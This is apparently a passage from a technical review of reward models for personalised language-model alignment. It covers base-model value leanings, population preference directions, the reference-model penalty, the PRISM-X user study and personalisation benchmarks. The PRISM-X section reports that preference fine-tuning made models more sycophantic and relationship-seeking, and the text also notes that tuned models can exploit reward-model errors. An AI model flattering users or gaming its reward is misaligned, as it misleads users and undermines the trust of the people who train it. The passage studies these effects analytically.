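On average, both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

The questions about the worst thing help check whether a model scores some words highly whatever the question. The pattern reversed for agency and communion, as it should if the scores reflect values. The check gave mixed results for a list of moral words. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst, which looks more like a tendency to score those words highly than a preference for authority.

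### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the base models should show them too. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave each of 82 nouns as the answer. Llama favoured agency words and Gemma favoured communion words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions, whose training included no preference data.

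They also turned the comparison into a reward model. When developers tune a language model on a reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to the answer's original probability times e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. It follows that, for any two language models, the difference between their log-probabilities for an answer is, up to a constant, the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

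Very rare tokens spoil this measure, because a rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion is a huge change in log-probability that nobody would ever notice. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. A word that rises from 5% to 20% scores 0.17, while the rare token scores almost nothing. To test the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

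Of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, lower than every other token except a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger base models don't seem to solve the problem.

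### How long the difference survives training

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a three-billion-parameter Llama model and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed.

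They then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. Overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma on these two dimensions took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third base model, Qwen, leaned even more toward communion than Gemma did, and it still differed from the other two after training on all 106,000 comparisons. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve much of the base model.

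Personalisation datasets provide much less than these amounts. The replication of LoRe on Community Alignment, for example, had only about 27,000 training pairs and left the body of the reward model frozen.

LoRe's anchor uses the head of the Skywork reward model, one of the six Llama-based models in the study. A rater whose scores stay close to that head therefore probably inherits some of Llama's leaning toward agency. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because these tests used single words and real responses run to paragraphs. The 2025 study did find similar patterns in a search for high-scoring answers several tokens long, but neither study measured how much the leaning affects the choice between two ordinary answers.

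*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) instead compares reward models with opinion surveys. It used seven reward models, none of them Skywork, to score the answer options to survey questions, then converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Ranking the groups by how closely they matched each model gave a similar order for all seven (average rank correlation 0.67), and the closest match was with people from the South who had less formal education. So reward models can differ in their values and still favour the same groups.

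The agreement may partly reflect how divided each group is. A reward model that scores the options almost equally produces nearly equal probabilities, which will be closest to the answers of a group whose members disagree, whatever they believe. The same problem affects the overall match with PRISM's participants, which ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. The spread of a model's scores changes the match even when their order stays the same.

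### Reading the population direction

A population direction has no such history, because the fit derives it from the raters' comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues tried to identify its values by comparing it with eleven named concepts. For each concept, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pairs of responses, one high and one low on that concept. The average difference between the paired responses' representations gives a concept direction. Its cosine with the population direction measures how closely the two align, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

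The table shows the readings for 941 Community Alignment raters. The third column gives the readings after removing the part of the population direction that points along the pretrained head. The last column gives the cosine between two versions of a concept direction written by different language models, which is relevant to a test described below.

| Concept | Population direction | Head's part removed | Pretrained head | Agreement between two authors |
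|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.252 | 0.76 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.494 | |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.063 | −0.042 | 0.78 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.408 | 0.83 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.362 | 0.93 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.030 | −0.394 | −0.25 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.457 | |
| Sycophancy | −0.032 | −0.020 | −0.401 | |
| Safety | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.424 | |
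| Values | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.444 | |
| Creativity | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.383 | 0.95 |

The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/64 (0.016) in size, and about 95% of such cosines fall within 0.03 of zero. The first seven concepts lie outside the range that 10,000 random directions produced, and the last four lie inside it. When the researchers shuffled which response in each pair counted as preferred and refitted the direction, no concept differed detectably from chance, so the readings reflect what raters chose.

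A cosine of 0.077 is still very small, since it means that confidence accounts for 0.6% of the direction's squared length. The eleven concepts also overlap heavily. The directions for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, and the researchers calculate that the whole set amounts to about three and a half independent concepts. The head's cosine of 0.44 with "values" is therefore weak evidence that the head rewards moral values in particular, because a general preference for good answers could also explain it.

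The population direction's readings for these concepts came mostly from the new raters, whatever those readings measure. After Eldagla and colleagues removed the direction's small overlap with the head, the reading for confidence kept about 90% of its size and helpfulness about 80%, while fluency rose slightly. These figures contradict their conclusion that the direction inherits most of its alignment with the concepts from that overlap.

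### How two directions can look different and rank alike

The population direction is almost at right angles to the pretrained head, with a cosine of 0.01 on PRISM and 0.05 on Community Alignment. Their scores still correlate at 0.63 and 0.75, respectively, and the population direction predicts better on both datasets.

The two measures can disagree because a cosine counts every dimension equally, while scores depend most on the dimensions along which responses differ. Suppose responses have three independent features, and typically differ by 10 on the first and by 0.5 on each of the others. One direction weights the features 1, 10 and 0, and another weights them 1, 0 and 10. The cosine between these directions is 1/101, or about 0.01. But the first feature typically moves both scores by 10, while each of the others moves only one score, by 5. The correlation between the scores is therefore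 100/125, or 0.8.

In representations of text, a few directions tend to hold most of the variance. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that cosine measures similarity poorly in this case, and that it recovers when those directions are removed.

The published figures show that responses vary much more along some directions in the Skywork representation than along others. On Community Alignment, removing the component along the head from the population direction lowers the correlation with the head's scores from 0.75 to 0.08. The population direction has a cosine of only 0.05 with the head, so to produce this drop, responses must differ about twenty times as much along the head as along the rest of the population direction. The component along the head therefore accounts for about half the variation in the population direction's scores, although it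 makes up only 0.3% of that direction's squared length.

That small part also contains useful information. Removing it lowers accuracy on Community Alignment from 70.5% to 66.3%, although the paper's text describes accuracy as unchanged. That description fits PRISM, where accuracy falls only from 63.3% to 62.9%. On PRISM, the remaining scores still correlate with the head's at 0.55, so most of the similarity comes through other features, as in the example above.

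The fitting method partly explains the near right angle. Averaging the differences between preferred and rejected responses gives a direction that has a cosine of 0.43 with the head on PRISM and 0.45 on Community Alignment, and predicts choices about as well as the head does. A Bradley-Terry fit gives less weight to a dimension along which responses vary a lot, because even a small weight there moves the scores. The same raters' choices can therefore seem close to the old head's values or unrelated to them, depending on the method used to summarise the choices.

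This also affects the concept readings. A concept direction is an average difference between responses, so its cosine with a direction from a Bradley-Terry fit is likely to be small even if the concept has a large effect on scores. The head's larger cosines therefore don't show that it weights helpfulness several times as heavily as the new raters do. It would be fairer to score the contrasting texts with each direction and count how often the helpful one scores higher.

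The researchers' other comparison has the same weakness. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation into thousands of simpler features, and listed the 50 features closest to each direction. The lists for the population direction and the head shared one feature on PRISM and two on Community Alignment. But closeness is again measured by angle, so the result adds little to what the cosine showed.

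### A stable ranking and an unstable vector

The direction also changes with the sample of raters. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one direction to each half of the 941 raters. The two directions were about equally accurate and their scores correlated at 0.92, but the cosine between them was only 0.37. The raters' comparisons therefore determine the ranking of responses quite precisely but leave the direction behind it uncertain.

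Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give the general reason in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Some directions in a representation hardly affect a model's outputs, so adding one to a vector barely changes what the model does. For a reward head, these are the directions along which the responses people compare hardly differ. Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They obtained vectors for traits such as politeness by two methods and found similar effects on a language model's output, despite cosines between the vectors as low as −0.54, but the effects would also look similar if neither vector did much.

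If the two halves' directions differ only by independent noise, the cosine of 0.37 between them implies a cosine of about 0.74 between the direction fitted to all 941 raters and the one that unlimited raters would give. Correcting for this would raise the reading for confidence from 0.077 to only about 0.10, so noise in the population direction is not the main reason the concept readings are small.

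### The same concept from two authors

The concept directions are uncertain too. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions for six of the concepts and compared the resulting directions. The cosine between the two directions for each concept averaged 0.67, or 0.85 with the concept of repetition excluded. For repetition it was −0.25, meaning the two directions pointed partly in opposite ways. Both sets of text looked correct on inspection.

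When the researchers split one author's pairs in half, the two halves gave directions with a cosine between 0.85 and 0.99, so too few examples can't explain the disagreement. Each author illustrates a concept consistently, but the texts must also differ in something besides the concept, such as length or tone.

If two versions of "confidence" have a cosine of 0.76, a direction with a reading of 0.077 on the first could, geometrically, have any reading between about −0.6 and 0.7 on the second. The actual results were much better, since the concepts kept their order with the second author's text and only diversity fell below the chance threshold. But the sign for repetition depends on who wrote the examples, so these readings don't show whether raters dislike repetition.

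*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the same Skywork head with concept directions built from different contrasting text. The cosine for confidence was 0.26, close to the 0.25 above, but the cosine for helpfulness was 0.29, compared with 0.49 above. The head also had a positive cosine with both confidence and hedging, which ought to point in opposite directions. Both concept directions probably contain something else that the head rewards.

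Nadaf also added each concept to the model's internal representation and measured the change in reward. The results are probably not independent evidence. For all six concepts, the change was almost exactly 2.9 times the cosine, which is what one would expect if the concept was added just before the reward head, where the change follows from the cosine by arithmetic. In a small test with actual responses, the Skywork model scored confident answers lower, the opposite of what the cosine suggests, but two pairs of responses are too few to settle the matter.

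### What one can claim about encoded values

The evidence on the pretrained head supports a claim about behaviour. Reward models built on Llama score words about individual achievement relatively higher than those built on Gemma do, and the difference starts in the base model. The evidence on the population direction supports a weaker claim. Community Alignment's raters seem to share a mild preference for confident, fluent and well-formatted answers, since those three readings stood out from chance with both authors. Movva and colleagues also found that these raters tend to prefer lists to prose, which fits the formatting reading.

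The readings don't rule out moral values in the population direction. The reading for "values" was 0.030, just inside the range expected by chance, and the reading for factuality was 0.035, just outside it. An average can also hide values that individual raters hold strongly. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, PRISM's participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. If raters also disagree about which values an answer should express, their preferences will partly cancel in the average, while the shared preference for fluent writing remains.

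Token search could give a clearer answer. Anyone with the Skywork model could replace its head with the population direction and score the whole vocabulary again. This would avoid concept directions and show whether the new raters' choices had reduced the leaning toward agency. Eldagla and colleagues suggest token search as a fallback but don't report this test.

### Whose average it is

The term "population direction" makes the direction sound more representative than it is. Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. They matched samples of at least 300 people to the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. The matching makes the two large samples more representative of their countries, but their size gives those countries extra weight in the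 dataset. A direction fitted to PRISM therefore averages the preferences of English-speaking online workers, who are disproportionately British and American.

Zhang and colleagues hired Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling platform, paying $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The dataset includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the population direction doesn't use it. Eldagla and colleagues also kept only English data, so French, Italian and Brazilian annotators probably have little influence on the direction. The 15,000 people in the separate, nationally representative survey have no influence on it.

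A sample of people can choose a language model that serves the average person well but some groups badly. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 Americans, with each panel choosing one model for everybody. The American sample as a whole rated the all-white panels' choices at least as highly as those of representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off with the all-white panels' choices.

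PRISM's responses resemble one another, which made its null result hard to interpret and also limits which values its average can contain. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday questions from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that favoured traditional values over secular ones. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Even perfectly representative raters would therefore have left little evidence about traditional values in PRISM.

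The averages from the two datasets do not transfer well. The direction fitted to PRISM ranks 59.8% of Community Alignment's held-out pairs correctly, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained head and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment itself. The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their raters, so we can't attribute the whole gap to values. But for Community Alignment's raters, the average of PRISM's participants would be a worse starting point than the pretrained head.

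## Whether a personalised reward changes what users receive

Users never see a reward model's scores, which affect the responses they receive only when engineers use the scores to train a language model or to choose among the responses it writes. This language model is the second model that users share, and it makes the responses they receive more similar.

### The pull of the reference model

Engineers usually tune a language model to maximise

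average reward − β × divergence from the reference model.

The reference model is the language model before tuning, and everyone shares it. The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler measure from earlier, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one response to another changes the reward and the penalty by the same amount. This gives the formula from the previous section, except that β now divides the reward, so a large β means a strong penalty:

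new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the reference model produces a certain type of response 1% of the time, and a rater's reward for it is 2 points higher than for anything else. With β at 1, the odds of that type rise from 1:99 to 7.4:99, so the rater still gets it only about 7% of the time, even though the reward model is exactly right. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the same rater would choose it over another type in 88% of comparisons.

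The table shows how often a rater would get the preferred type, given the same reward advantage of 2.

| Reference model produces it | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% of the time | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% of the time | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A rater with the opposite taste, who scores the rare type 2 points below the common type, would get the rare type 0.1% of the time at β = 1. These two raters would disagree about most comparisons, but both would receive the common type about 93% of the time.

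Shrinkage makes the effect smaller still. In the earlier example, a rater with four comparisons kept 36% of their departure from the baseline. If the baseline is neutral about the rare type, the estimated advantage falls from 2 to 0.72, and the rater gets that type only 2% of the time. More comparisons would weaken the shrinkage but not the reference penalty, so a rater with four thousand comparisons would still get the rare type only 7% of the time.

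Lowering β gives the reward more weight, but it also makes it easier for the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Cai and colleagues warn that this problem can be worse for personalised rewards, because they are learned from limited and possibly narrow feedback. Engineers could instead start from a reference model that produces a wider range of responses. If it produced the rare type 10% of the time, the same reward would raise that to 45% with no change in β.

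Choosing among finished responses has a similar limit. Suppose engineers sample sixteen responses and keep the one with the highest reward. If the model produces a certain type of response 1% of the time, the sixteen will include one only about 15% of the time, so even a perfect reward model can't deliver that type more often.

### Two years later, the same people

These limits come from arithmetic. To find out whether people notice any difference, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM's participants back about two years after they had supplied their preferences. The 530 who returned were born in 52 countries, though 42% were born in Britain or the United States. Each compared four language models:

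- Base was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary public model.
- DPFT, for "diverse preference fine-tuning", was the same model trained on the pooled preferences of PRISM's participants.
- PPFT, for "personalised preference fine-tuning", used the same preferences but also learned an embedding for each participant. It was a version of P-RLHF in which each person's embedding is a mixture of ten shared ones.
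- Prompting gave an untuned Llama model a written description of the participant. The researchers varied the model's size and whether the description included only demographic facts or also a summary of past preferences.

Participants talked to all four models side by side without knowing which was which. They did this four times, once on any subject, once on something tied to their values, once on something controversial, and once on their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they picked the best reply to their opening message, continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the models. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10, although no money changed hands.

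| Model | Picked as best opening reply | Rating out of 100, against Base | Weekly price, against Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPFT | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| DPFT | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | | |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The final rankings show most clearly what personalising added. A model fitted to them estimates that PPFT beats Base with probability 0.59 and DPFT does so with probability 0.58, while PPFT beats DPFT with probability 0.51 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.53). Nearly all the benefit came from training on other people's preferences along with the user's own.

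Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for PPFT than for DPFT, a statistically significant gap, but the gap depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. DPFT failed to produce a reply more often than the other models, and the main analysis adjusts for this. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped every trial with a failure, the gap shrank to about 0.7 points, and when they dropped every participant who had one, to 0.4 points.

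This fits the finding that personal departures added almost nothing to held-out accuracy, but the experiment's design could have hidden a real effect. PRISM supplied only about twenty rated turns per person. All the models were told to keep replies to around 50 words, which left little room for differences in length or detail. The reference penalty probably mattered less, since β was 0.5 for both fine-tuned models.

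DPFT may also have been partly personalised already. A pooled model can give different styles of answer to people who ask different questions, because it learns what works for each kind of question. Kirk and colleagues suggest that participants who returned to their old topics would have benefited from this. A change in taste over two years is a less likely explanation, because when participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still represented their preferences.

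The experiment also lacked a condition in which people talked to PPFT with somebody else's embedding, so even PPFT's small lead could come from the different training procedure rather than individual taste.

### What fine-tuning changed for everyone

Fine-tuning changed the responses, and much of the change was the same for everybody. The opening replies of the two fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for Base and 262 for Prompting. The odds that a participant would pick a reply rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters. Prompting's replies were the shortest, so its poor result is weak evidence about whether written descriptions capture people's tastes. Adjusting for length removed Prompting's disadvantage in the opening choices and the rankings. It also reduced the advantage of both fine-tuned models over Base, DPFT's more than PPFT's.

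The researchers then had another language model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations for four traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. At a given length, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each additional point of specificity, 2.3 higher for sycophancy and 1.1 higher for relationship-seeking.

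Kirk and colleagues see a feedback loop between training and ratings. People prefer agreeable replies when they compare them, training on those comparisons makes the model more agreeable, and people prefer the more agreeable replies again. If developers trained on the new ratings, the next model would presumably be even more agreeable. The experiment covered only one round, so it doesn't show how far the loop would go or whether people would tire of the flattery. It does show that a shared taste for agreement can change what everyone receives more than their individual tastes do.

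### Simulated users and real ones

Much personalisation research uses language models in place of human raters, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, it ranked the four conversations the real person had held, and in the other, it held and ranked its own.

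Averaged over everyone, the simulations agreed well with people. Both ranked the two fine-tuned models highest, Base third and Prompting last, although the simulation given the real conversations put DPFT slightly ahead of PPFT.

The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals. The table compares each simulation with the ranking given by the person it simulated. As an upper limit, it also compares people's rankings with their own ratings of the same conversations.

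| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| Simulation with its own conversations | 32% | 0.11 |
| Simulation reading the real conversations | 40% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 69% | 0.57 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.22 means that the simulation ranked 61% of pairs in the same order as the person did. Developers can use a simulation this weak to learn that fine-tuning is popular, but not whether a particular person would prefer a response tailored to them.

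The order of the models on the page also affected the simulated users far more than it affected people. In the version where GPT-4o had its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time.

Simulated conversations also developed differently from real ones. Kirk and colleagues scored each message for sycophancy and tested whether one side's score predicted the other's next score. With real people, each extra point in the model's message predicted 0.06 more points in the person's next message, and each extra point in the person's message predicted 0.15 more points in the model's reply. The second link reversed with simulated users, whose more sycophantic messages got slightly less sycophantic replies. Real people and models also reinforced each other's relationship-seeking, but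 simulated users and models did not.

The paper calls this mutual reinforcement, but it is weak. These figures, combined with how strongly each side's score persists from one turn to the next, imply that an extra point of sycophancy shrinks by more than half every turn. The links are also correlations, so a change of subject could have changed both scores at once. Even so, a test with simulated users would have missed the pattern.

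### Does a more accurate reward give better responses?

PRISM-X tested one personalisation method. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compared many, including LoRe, PReF and variational preference learning. They used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and adds a reward at each step of writing. Every candidate for the next token gets the score

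log-probability under the shared model + λ × personal reward,

and the highest-scoring candidate wins. This is the logarithm of the earlier formula, with λ in place of 1/β, applied to one token at a time. Only the shared model's most likely tokens are candidates, so the reward can't introduce a token that the shared model considers very unlikely.

The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on held-out pairs, then what they call policy accuracy, the share of those pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher combined score. The reward can rank a pair correctly while the combined score ranks it incorrectly. For example, if the reward favours the preferred response by 1 point but that response's log-probability is 3 points lower, the combined score with λ = 1 favours the other response.

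On a version of Reddit TL;DR with simple differences in style, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. On PRISM it was between 0.17 and 0.29. These figures show how well accuracy predicts the ranking of existing responses, but they do not measure the quality of new ones. They are also imprecise. The TL;DR figures rest on only eight methods, and two unrelated measures compared across so few would typically show a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative.

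On TL;DR, LoRe had a held-out accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%, compared with 62% to 65% for the unguided language models, so the accuracy of its reward carried over to the policy. A simpler method with a small network for each rater had a held-out accuracy of 77%, but its policy accuracy was only 50% to 55%. On PRISM, a pooled reward model had an accuracy of 64.5%, higher than the 62.7% of the best personalised model.

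Rezk and colleagues measured the quality of new text by having a language model write titles for researchers' abstracts and counting the words each title shared with the researcher's own. Across methods, the rank correlation between held-out accuracy and this score was between −0.11 and −0.15, which is too close to zero to mean much with so few methods. With a three-billion-parameter language model, the score was 45.1 with guidance from either a pooled reward model (85% accuracy) or LoRe (66% accuracy), and 44.9 without guidance. Most likely, neither reward changed many words because the shared language model's own probabilities mostly determined which words it chose.

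The pooled reward model still scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. A developer who evaluated the system with the same reward that guided it would have reported that guidance improved nearly every title.

Larger language models did better when shown eight relevant examples of a researcher's past preferences than when guided by a reward. The model with seven billion parameters scored 48.9 with the examples and 46.0 with the best reward-guided method. With the two smallest models, the examples did no better than the best reward. Examples in the prompt change the language model's own probabilities, so the reward doesn't have to overcome them. But researchers often write about the same subjects, so past titles may have supplied useful vocabulary as well as evidence of taste.

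### A benchmark of personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular person wants. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different person and with a list of points that person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered those points and another that avoided them.

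Gemini 3 Flash itself had the highest accuracy at telling the two apart, 75.9% on lifestyle questions. It had no information about the person asking, so it could rely only on a general sense of quality. When the researchers gave it the person's own list, its accuracy rose to 98–99% in all three subject areas. The hard part is working out what someone wants, since a model given that information can apply it almost perfectly.

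A general sense of quality may work this well partly because the preferred responses were also better in other ways. Human annotators rated the preferred responses between 4.9 and 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts better output. They used six ordinary reward models to choose the best of sixteen responses from a small language model, then to train that model. Another language model judged the results against each person's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgements was 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training. Both are higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with six reward models, chance alone typically gives a correlation of about 0.45, positive or negative. The least accurate reward model, which was close to guessing on some subjects, came second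 in both tests.

These correlations don't contradict those of Rezk and colleagues. Rezk and colleagues mostly tested personalised rewards and counted words shared with a real title, while Ma and colleagues tested rewards that are the same for everyone and used a judge who knew what each person wanted. Neither study compared enough reward models to tell a weak relationship from none.

A reward model's accuracy is probably only weakly linked to what users receive after tuning. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but the formula for tuning depends on how much higher. Reward gaps of 0.1 and 2 in favour of the better response both count as correct predictions, but at β = 1 the smaller gap raises the odds of that response by about 11%, while the larger multiplies them by more than seven. Accuracy is also measured on a fixed set of responses, but tuning can lead the language model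 to write new kinds of response that the reward model wasn't trained on and may score far too highly.

The training runs by Ma and colleagues show how much this can matter, because they used no reference penalty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untuned language model's responses scored 0.14 on average. When each of six reward models chose the best of sixteen responses, the average rose to between 0.18 and 0.23. After training, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.33, and two of the six reward models had made the language model worse at giving people what they wanted.
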